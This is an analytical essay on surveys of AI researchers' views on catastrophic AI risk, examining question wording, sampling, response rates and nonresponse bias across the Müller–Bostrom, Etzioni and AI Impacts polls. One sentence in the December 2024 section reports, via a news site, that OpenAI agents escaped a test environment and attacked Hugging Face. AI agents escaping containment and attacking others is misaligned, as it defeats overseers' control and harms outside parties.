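# Using surveys of AI researchers to show how opinion on catastrophic AI risk is distributed

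## What it takes to measure the size of a camp

Since the early 1970s, researchers have polled people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about whether machines might one day do humanity grave harm. Experts disagree about the risk, and anyone who describes the disagreement, whether a journalist or a government assessor, should give readers some idea of how many experts hold each view. That number is harder to get than it looks. In 2016, two surveys of prominent AI researchers were used to support opposite headlines, even though their findings hardly conflicted.

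### Two surveys, two headlines

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earlier survey, which went out in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the hundred most cited living authors in the field (TOP100). Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would exist one day. They then answered the question "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" by dividing 100% among five options, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

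| Group | Invited | Answers | Response rate | Mean for "on balance bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

The last two figures in the bottom row add up to 31%, which Müller and Bostrom summarised as a chance of about one in three. The conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 answers, were more pessimistic than the others. Among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, the same sum is about a fifth. Müller and Bostrom described this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which seems inconsistent with their remark that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work.

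Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the reliance on such surveys in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and arranged a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people with a long record of significant work in the field. Eighty (41%) answered. The poll's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review*, under a subtitle to the effect that few of the people who should really know believe AI threatens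 humanity.

But Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that a question about dates cannot reveal who sees a threat. Etzioni had inferred a lack of concern by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years", which put him among the supposedly unworried. The dates were also consistent with the earlier survey, in which the median TOP100 respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as fairly have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

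They also gave a count of their own: more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This count does at least concern harm, but it supports their title less than it seems to, because it combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad. A respondent who expected lasting mass unemployment and nothing worse could well be in that majority. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he defended his article as a source of data, but he did not address the complaint that his poll contained no question about a threat.

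Each side could claim that the experts agreed with it because the sides had different lists of experts, asked them different questions, and decided only afterwards which answers counted as worry.

### False balance and its proposed remedy

A writer who quotes one expert from each side instead of citing survey figures shows how far apart opinions are, but not how many researchers hold each one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) begins with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Quoted together, the two men can look like the leaders of equal camps. They may be, or each may have only a handful of followers, with most of the field somewhere in between.

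False balance is the presentation of opposed views as equally common, or equally well supported, when they are not. The term comes from criticism of journalism. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) takes its main example from news coverage of climate change, in which deniers still appear opposite a nearly unanimous profession. The usual proposed remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists quote both sides and also say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. The BBC Trust and the American broadcaster NPR have both issued similar advice. An official assessment of AI risk that took this approach would print the size of each camp beside the arguments.

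Koehler's experiments suggest that giving readers the percentages may not fully correct the impression left by quoting one expert from each side. In one, 393 American participants saw how a standing panel of economists had voted on a policy statement. Some statements had lopsided votes (93% agreed with one about a carbon tax and 2% disagreed), and others had close votes (38% agreed with one about the minimum wage and 36% disagreed). A control group saw only the percentages. Everyone else also read one comment from each side, with a label that explained the selection. On the lopsided statements, this second group perceived less agreement among the economists than the control group did and was less willing to let that agreement guide government policy, even though the exact percentages were on the same screen.

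Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, got a similarly disappointing result with mock television debates about vaccination. They found no evidence that having five advocates face one denier, instead of three against three, reduced the damage to viewers' attitudes. Warning viewers about false balance before the debate did reduce it.

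In these studies, however, the true distribution of opinion was never in doubt. The economists belonged to a known panel and voted on a fixed statement. With vaccines, the majority also has the evidence on its side, so counting opinions and weighing evidence lead to the same conclusion. That may not hold for a technology that does not yet exist. A survey of AI researchers might correct the impression that two views are equally common, but it would be much weaker evidence on whether they are equally well supported.

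### The four parts of a camp

A camp is the set of people in a defined population whose answer to a defined question falls in a stated range. To interpret a claim like "X% of experts think Y", readers therefore need to know the population, the respondents, the question and the cut-off. Dafoe and Russell's "more than half" is a good example because readers can work out all four.

Every survey needs a sampling frame, the list from which its organisers draw the people they invite, and "AI experts" could refer to many different lists. One group surveyed was the hundred most cited living authors, which is at least a clear rule. The choice of list affects the results. The AGI conference attendees' mean for "extremely bad" was three times that of the most cited authors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who came to an event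 on the subject at Harvard, against 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023, though differences in wording, answer format and date probably explain part of the gap.

In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) are wary of surveying only the real specialists. Very narrow groups yield few answers and are prone to self-selection and echo-chamber effects, and people have used the notion of a "true expert" to exclude important voices.

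The respondents are the members of the population who reply. The response rate is their share of the people the invitation reached, and non-response bias is the error that arises when their opinions differ from everyone else's. Of the TOP100, 29 replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. In that case, the camp makes up 15% of the TOP100 if none of the other 71 authors agree with those 15, and 86% if all of them do.

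Müller and Bostrom knew that non-respondents might hold different views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, had refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email, and three responded. They found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they compared the three with the other respondents only on that question, so the check doesn't show how non-respondents see the danger. High response rates are rare in this kind of work. Vickers and colleagues designed a survey that takes ten seconds and had a colleague at each scientist's own institution send the invitation. They received answers from 6,807 of 20,085 people, about a third, which they regard as high.

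The question comes in two main types. Müller and Bostrom asked for an elicited probability, a number from 0 to 100% for how likely an outcome is. In an agreement-scale question, respondents say how far they agree with a statement or pick one of a few ordered options. The oldest poll on the subject used this second type. In the early 1970s the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to his summary, which Müller and Bostrom quote, about half of those who answered on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines chose "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". These answers already divide respondents into camps, though Michie did not record how many people answered.

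A question's wording can change people's answers even when its subject stays the same, which survey researchers call a framing effect. The conditions a question sets also affect how its answers should be read. Seven of the 170 answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey said that HLMI would never become even 50% likely, but the same respondents then had to judge its impact assuming it would exist. The one-in-three figure is therefore a probability given HLMI, and anyone who doubts that HLMI will come should assign a lower probability to the harm itself.

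Measuring the size of a camp requires a cut-off that determines which answers count as belonging to it. Dafoe and Russell chose 15% and called it "substantial", but someone else might reasonably have chosen 5% or 50%. Müller and Bostrom's published table of answers on the impact of HLMI reports only means, which don't determine how many respondents fall above any given cut-off.

### Three claims that look alike

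If a hundred researchers each give catastrophe a 5% chance, their mean estimate is 5%. The mean is also 5% if five of them are certain of catastrophe and 95 rule it out, but the median, or middle answer, drops from 5% to zero. Writers often confuse how likely catastrophe is, how likely researchers believe it is, and how many researchers hold that belief. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers "think" there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Those headlines were based on an AI Impacts survey in which half of the respondents answered 5% or more. The 5% figure is the median answer, not an estimate of the danger itself, and it doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

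Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. But a few lines later they treated that perception as reason enough to study the dangers of superintelligence before it is too late.

"Wipes out humanity" is also inexact. The AI Impacts question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowered people may survive, but they have permanently lost control of their future. Both can be called extinction-level outcomes, though a respondent may have had only one of them in mind. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire used a similar term, "existential catastrophe", but only in parentheses and without a definition. Studies also ask about less severe catastrophes that humanity would survive, and each sets its own threshold for deaths or damage. An outcome that is "on balance bad"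 is less severe still and need not involve a catastrophe. Combining answers about outcomes of different severity makes the camp larger but less clearly defined.

### Whether to cite the surveys at all

Supporters of citing these surveys can argue that readers of an assessment will form some idea of how opinion divides even if it gives no number, and that the idea will probably be a bad one if all they have is two quotations. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. Even a poor survey can rule out some claims. At least 15 of the hundred most cited authors gave a bad outcome a chance of 15% or more, whatever the 71 who did not respond believe, and that is enough to refute the claim that the worry exists only outside the field.

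Critics argue that these numbers do harm because they look like measurements. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "pseudo-quantification" for presenting speculation as a number. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Several of its questions required him to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answers to them could support alarming conclusions. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

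Even if researchers' opinions are ill-founded, a survey can still count how many hold them. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questions the count itself. She objects that the organisers left out the main AI ethics conferences, and that the people who respond are more likely to be junior or keen to be heard. She ignored her own invitation. Disclosing the response rate in a footnote may not do much to prevent readers from being misled. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They knew the interviewers had picked him for his unusual cruelty, but still drew conclusions about prison guards in general. If readers treat a survey percentage the same way, a bad count could mislead them more than no count would.

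## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and her collaborators write to everyone on the author lists of leading publication venues whose address they can find. They have kept nearly all of the questions the same so that the surveys can be compared.

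| Wave | Venues | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median for "extremely bad" outcomes | Median for extinction or similar (general wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | not in press accounts | 10% |

In these surveys, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

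The first three rows of the table record researchers' past opinions about the technology of the time. The 2022 respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 respondents answered less than a year after it.

### How the 2023 survey worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, whose sampling frame consisted of people who had published peer-reviewed research in the previous year at any of six venues. Three are the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two are conferences with a wider range of AI topics (AAAI and IJCAI), and one is a journal (JMLR). Most of the venues are conferences because machine-learning researchers publish most of their work there. The two earlier waves drew only on NeurIPS and ICML.

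Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and offered payment. About 15% took part. Selecting people by conference authorship is a simple rule that doesn't require anyone to judge who is an expert. It also gives a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory. Respondents had spent a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest.

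The questionnaire was much too long for most people to answer in one sitting, so each respondent received a random selection of questions. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. For example, each person estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, which gave the team about 250 estimates per task. Random assignment also let the team try different wordings of the same question on comparable groups.

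Under this design, only about a quarter of the respondents answered a question about extinction within the next 100 years, because the rest received a different version and never saw it. Some readers concluded that the rest had skipped the question, a misunderstanding that AI Impacts' *FAQ* tries to correct. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, compared with 97% and 95% for the two kinds of question about extinction-level outcomes.

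The first kind closely resembles Müller and Bostrom's question. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so respondents had to decide for themselves what else counts as extremely bad.

The other kind came near the end of the questionnaire. Respondents gave a probability for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without any instruction to assume HLMI. They saw one of three versions:

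- The general version, which about half of them received, gave the cause as "future AI advances".
- The loss-of-control version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version was the general version with "within the next 100 years" added.

### Why the 2023 camp is 38% or 51%

The median respondent in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance, and the mean was 9%. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a mean of 8% a decade earlier, though they were asked about a less capable machine.

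The median answers to the direct question were 5% for the general version, 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the 100-year version. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reused the 1,321 answers to the general version as a human benchmark for language models, and gives their mean as 16.2%. That mean is hard to reconcile with the 9% for "extremely bad" in the five-way question. If anything, the 9% should be higher than the mean, because nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the five-way question assumes that HLMI arrives.

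Grace and colleagues report in their abstract that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These figures are the lowest and highest of four percentages, one for each question, not a margin of error around a single percentage. The 38% comes from the "extremely bad" question, and the 51% comes from the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median as high as 10%. Depending on the question, then, respondents who see a risk of 10% or more are a clear minority or a bare majority of the same sample in the same month. If an assessment prints the range without the questions, readers can't tell which question each figure comes from.

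Respondents also do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. In the same survey, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Anyone reporting how many researchers are "worried" has to decide whether to count the third who expect AI to turn out well but give disaster a probability that most people would find alarming in any other technology.

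### A still median and a moving share

Grace and her co-authors published the 2016 results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median answers on the five-way question were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". (They add up to only 80% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.) The median for "extremely bad" was still 5% in the 2022 survey, published as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and in the 2023 survey.

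The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome did fall, from 48% in 2022 to the 38% that Grace and colleagues reported for 2023. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of ten points between samples of this size. The expansion from two venues to six changed the mix of people and might have produced the gap, but Grace and colleagues found that the added venues made no notable difference to opinion. Researchers therefore seem to have become less inclined to give high answers. They did so in the same year that their combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, although one would expect the opposite if concern simply rose as the technology approached.

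The median was 5% in both surveys, so it did not reflect these changes. The group's share of respondents fell by about a fifth in a year.

### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts polled researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The accompanying description wrongly calls it the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

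The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team emailed 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

News reports tend to give a single set of figures for the extinction question. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, for example, gives 1,489 answers, a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. Portfolio's more detailed figures show that the 1,489 answers are to all three versions of the question combined, with a mean of 18.2%. The general version alone had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Of the 1,489 respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%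 for the same wave, which is consistent with these figures.

The two means are so close that the mix-up matters little within 2024, but it matters more in comparisons with 2023. The general version allows a fair comparison because its wording and the rule for choosing whom to invite stayed the same. Its median rose from 5% to 10% and its mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. Somewhat less than half of the respondents to this version gave 10% or more in 2023, and about half or more did in 2024. Even a small increase in that share would be enough to double the median if it took the share past half.

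The mean is a better guide, and it rose by a modest 2.1 points. If the 2024 answers were as scattered as those of 2023, and about half of the respondents again received the general version, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a change in who replied could account for part of the rise. Researchers probably did become somewhat more pessimistic during 2024, but it would be misleading to say that their concern doubled.

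Across the three versions of the extinction question combined, the share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more rose by somewhere between one and ten points from 2023 to 2024, when it reached 51%. The 2023 share can be estimated from the published figures. About a quarter of respondents saw the loss-of-control version, and 51% of them gave 10% or more. On the other two versions, the share was at least 38% but less than half. The combined share for 2023 was therefore between roughly 41% and 50%. Comparing the 51% with the 38% from 2023 would wrongly suggest a rise of 13 points, because that 38% is from the "extremely bad" question.

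Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania reports the 2024 answers to the "extremely bad" question, the only one of the four that goes back to 2016. Their accounts therefore don't show whether the 2023 decline on that measure continued or reversed.

Other results from the wave show that believing disaster is likely does not commit a researcher to any particular policy. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, Portfolio reports. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% favoured more safety research. About half of the respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, but only about a third chose a slower pace.

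The respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Nearer harms ranked highest, with 83% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 77% saying the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Concern had been similarly broad in the 2023 survey, where each of the eleven listed scenarios drew substantial or extreme concern from at least a third of respondents, according to AI Impacts.

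The December 2024 answers were published 21 months later. In July 2026, according to the SMARTmania article that cites the survey, agents built by the AI company OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, with about 700 of them taking part. In September, the head of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, called for slower AI development. The respondents answered before both events, so the survey cannot show what researchers have thought since.

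### The 2% median of 2019

In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts waves, a different team surveyed much the same population. Zhang and colleagues polled 296 researchers who had presented at ICML and NeurIPS, recontacting people who had answered the 2016 survey, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, lower than in the AI Impacts surveys.

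The medians of 5%, 2% and 5% may mean that concern fell by more than half in three years and recovered completely in the next three, but the questions also differed. AI Impacts describes the 2019 question as similar but not identical to its own. The two teams also defined HLMI differently. Zhang and colleagues used it to mean "human-level machine intelligence", reached once machines could collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent could reasonably think that the less capable machines in Zhang and colleagues' definition were less likely to lead to disaster.

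Recontacting the 2016 respondents was a good way to find out whether individuals had changed their minds. For this question, though, the definition had also changed, so even the same people's answers cannot show whether the result differed because of a change of opinion or the new definition. The 2% does show that the 5% median is less stable than its recurrence in three AI Impacts waves suggests. A writer could play down researchers' concern by citing the 2% from Zhang and colleagues, or play it up by citing the 10% from 2024. Both are medians from surveys of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences.

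### What Grace and her colleagues claim, and what they disclaim

The main claim in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 wave is that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, however the question is asked. The "at least" is inferred by comparing versions of the question. Anyone who gives 5% to extinction within 100 years should give no less to extinction at any time, and because respondents were randomly assigned to versions, the three groups should hold similar views.

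The inference holds only if people answer the different versions consistently, and the 2023 medians cast doubt on that. The loss-of-control version had a higher median than the general version, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The claim still holds, because the general version alone had a median of 5%.

Grace also argues that the surveys disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about an existential catastrophe. This is the more secure of her two claims, partly because it doesn't depend on whether the researchers' estimates are accurate. In 2023, roughly a thousand published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is much stronger evidence for the claim than the answers of Müller and Bostrom's handful of most cited authors.

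Grace and colleagues write that AI experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In the *FAQ*, Grace adds that the answers differ so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, rather than acting on the exact numbers.

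Grace also says it is unclear how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction. The team deliberately included disempowerment, and some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. She accepts that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Portfolio reports that the authors also caution that the 2024 sample does not represent all AI experts or the AI industry. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Yet Portfolio advertises its article with the claim that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The claim keeps the mention of disempowerment, but it generalizes from 51% of 1,489 respondents to all AI researchers.

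## Who answers and who does not

Portfolio's claim about half of AI researchers holds only if the people who did not answer AI Impacts' surveys think much like those who did. About 85% of those who received the invitation in 2023 answered no questions, as did about 90% in 2024. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were the most likely to reply. Grace and her colleagues have looked for signs of this and found few, though most of their evidence comes from people who did reply.

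### When a low response rate distorts a result

Survey methodologists think of everyone on an invitation list as having a response propensity, the probability that the person answers if asked. It might be 40% for a doctoral student with a free afternoon and 2% for the head of a laboratory. Let $p_i$ be the propensity of person $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that person gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 0 otherwise. About $\sum p_i$ people will answer, and about $\sum p_i y_i$ of them will hold the opinion. The share among respondents is roughly the second sum divided by the first. It differs from the share on the whole list by

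$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, y)}{\bar{p}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the mean propensity, usually estimated by the response rate. The covariance is positive if people who hold the opinion are more likely than others to answer, negative if they are less likely, and zero if opinion and answering are unrelated. If $y_i$ is instead the probability a person states, the same formula gives the bias of the mean.

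A low response rate adds no bias if the covariance between people's likelihood of responding and their answers is zero, a result that *Against All Odds*, a paper on falling response rates, traces to a 1988 derivation by Bethlehem. If the covariance isn't zero, a lower response rate increases the bias, so the same covariance produces twice the bias at a rate of 10% as at 20%. The covariance also differs from question to question, so the same 2,778 respondents could give an accurate picture of when researchers expect a robot to fold laundry and a badly skewed one of how many fear extinction.

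Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, pooled 59 studies designed to estimate nonresponse bias and found that the response rate was a poor guide to its size. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, drew the same conclusion from earlier work and complained that survey researchers and the public had still learned to rely on response rates. However, *Against All Odds* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, by Cornesse and Bosnjak, which found that lower response rates are associated with more bias.

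A response rate alone, whether 15% or 60%, doesn't show whether a survey is biased. That depends on whether people's opinions about AI risk affect their decision to answer, and there are general reasons to think they might. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists the salience of the topic and people's attitudes among the influences on participation. The effect may be large when people choose to attend an event knowing its topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites self-selection as one likely reason the Harvard audience gave much higher probabilities than AI researchers had.

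### What a 15% response rate leaves open

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The 2,778 respondents are 15% of the people at working addresses and about 13% of the authors on the original list. Anyone who answered at least one question counts as a respondent, according to the AI Impacts wiki.

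About 1,056 respondents (38%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Among everyone invited, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the 15,681 people who received the invitation and didn't answer hold it, to about 91%, if all of them do.

Neither 6% nor 91% is a believable figure for the true share of concerned researchers. The share could be 6% only if every concerned researcher on the list responded, compared with one in ten of the rest. It could be 91% only if every unconcerned researcher responded, compared with about one in sixteen of the concerned. But 6% is the only lower bound that requires no assumption about those who did not respond.

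A more useful calculation starts from how much likelier concerned researchers were to answer. Suppose they were $r$ times as likely as the others, and let $t$ be their true share of the invitation list. Concerned and unconcerned people then turn up among the respondents in the ratio $rt$ to $1 - t$, so the observed share is $s = rt/(rt + 1 - t)$. Solving for the true share gives

$$t = \frac{s}{s + r(1 - s)}$$

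The table applies this to the lowest and highest shares from 2023, which were 38% (the "extremely bad" question) and 51% (the loss-of-control version of the extinction question).

| Concerned researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to others (r) | True share if 38% of respondents are concerned | True share if 51% of respondents are concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 68% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% |
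| 1.5 | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 23% | 34% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% |

With $r = 2$, about 24% of concerned researchers and 12% of the others answered. The covariance is then 0.022, and dividing it by the response rate of 0.15 gives a bias of about 15 points, the gap between 38% and 23%.

The response rate does not appear in the formula for $t$, so if concerned researchers are twice as likely to answer, a survey with a 40% response rate overstates their share by the same amount as one with a 15% response rate. A higher rate helps only because it limits how large $r$ can be, and because whatever leads more people to answer may also make answering depend less on opinion.

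A modest difference in response rates could overturn the claim that the median researcher gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In 2023, 58% of respondents to the "extremely bad" question gave at least that chance. If researchers who hold that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer as those who don't, their true share would be just under half, and the true median would be below 5%.

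### The case for a large bias

Grace (2024) presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter, "lilly", praised the work but doubted that readers could learn much about the field from it. Lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI's risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently from those who did. Lilly later pointed out that several leading medical journals want response rates above 60%.

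Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that bias could only bring a share of 40% down to about 20% if concerned researchers were about three times more likely to answer than others. He found this implausible because recipients knew only that the survey was about progress in AI. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were around 1.5 to one. Adjusting for a difference of that size would put the share between 30% and 50%, roughly matching the formula above.

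lilly replied that with a response rate of 15% and good reason to expect bias, one can't rule it out. That is correct, but the good reason was itself an impression of what researchers think, formed in conversation with two computer science professors. Grace asked why that impression should be a less biased source than the survey. It probably isn't, since people's friends are also a selected sample, and a much smaller one. Neither side could point to a measurement of $r$. Christiano's estimate borrows the size of the demographic differences, and it is only a guess that differences of opinion matter about as much as differences in seniority or employer.

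Some researchers have explained why they did or didn't answer, and their accounts show at least how opinion could bias who responds. Dietterich told Scientific American that he read the questions in 2023 before declining, and objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His opinion clearly affected his participation. Mitchell, by contrast, generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work, which would bias the results only if busy researchers hold different views from others. Van Erven disliked the survey's emphasis on extinction about as much as Dietterich did, but he answered it.

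Distrust of the organisers could have the same effect as distrust of the questions. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism, a movement known for its worries about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and journalist who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with this focus. Someone who knows of the connection and resents it has a reason to ignore the survey invitation. Grace replied that she could do little about being associated with the movement, and that she has written at length against the argument that AI will drive humanity extinct.

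The bias might also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection in expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If these researchers are also less worried than others about AI's dangers, $r$ is below one and the surveys understate concern. But belief in AI's potential could equally make a researcher more worried, since AI that never becomes very capable is unlikely to end humanity.

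### What AI Impacts checked

AI Impacts first defends its 15% response rate as normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys that invited over 20,000 people could expect around 10%. A similar recent survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show whether the results are biased, because other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

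The vague invitation is a better defence, because a recipient who knew nothing about the project had no cue to answer or refuse based on their views on extinction. But the emails also named the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which the press had covered widely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients have become more likely to recognise the project with each wave.

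Grace has some evidence that recognising the organisations behind a survey has little effect on whether researchers respond. In 2022 she sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with warnings about AI. Before reminders, every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9%. She doesn't regard this as a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the email at the same time. A logo could also have attracted worried researchers and put off about as many sceptics, leaving the response rate almost unchanged.

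In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. They could look at three pages before the software required an answer, and the third mentions human extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the worry absurd, adding them to the respondents would lower the concerned share from 38% to 32%. If all of them were concerned, it would rise to 47%. This range does not account for the more than 15,000 people, 82% of those with working addresses, who never opened the survey.

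Offering money gave people a reason to answer that was unrelated to their views on AI. Before the main mailing, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another of the same size. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the survey team offered everyone, including the unpaid group, $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. Christiano noted that if people answer for the money, there is less room for selection by opinion but more for selection by income, which probably favours students and academics.

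The paid group in the pilot had a higher response rate. If its opinions had been distributed the same way as the unpaid group's, that would have been some evidence that researchers' opinions are unrelated to whether they answer. The published discussion of participation bias does not include this comparison, and extending the offer of payment to the unpaid group would have made it less clear.

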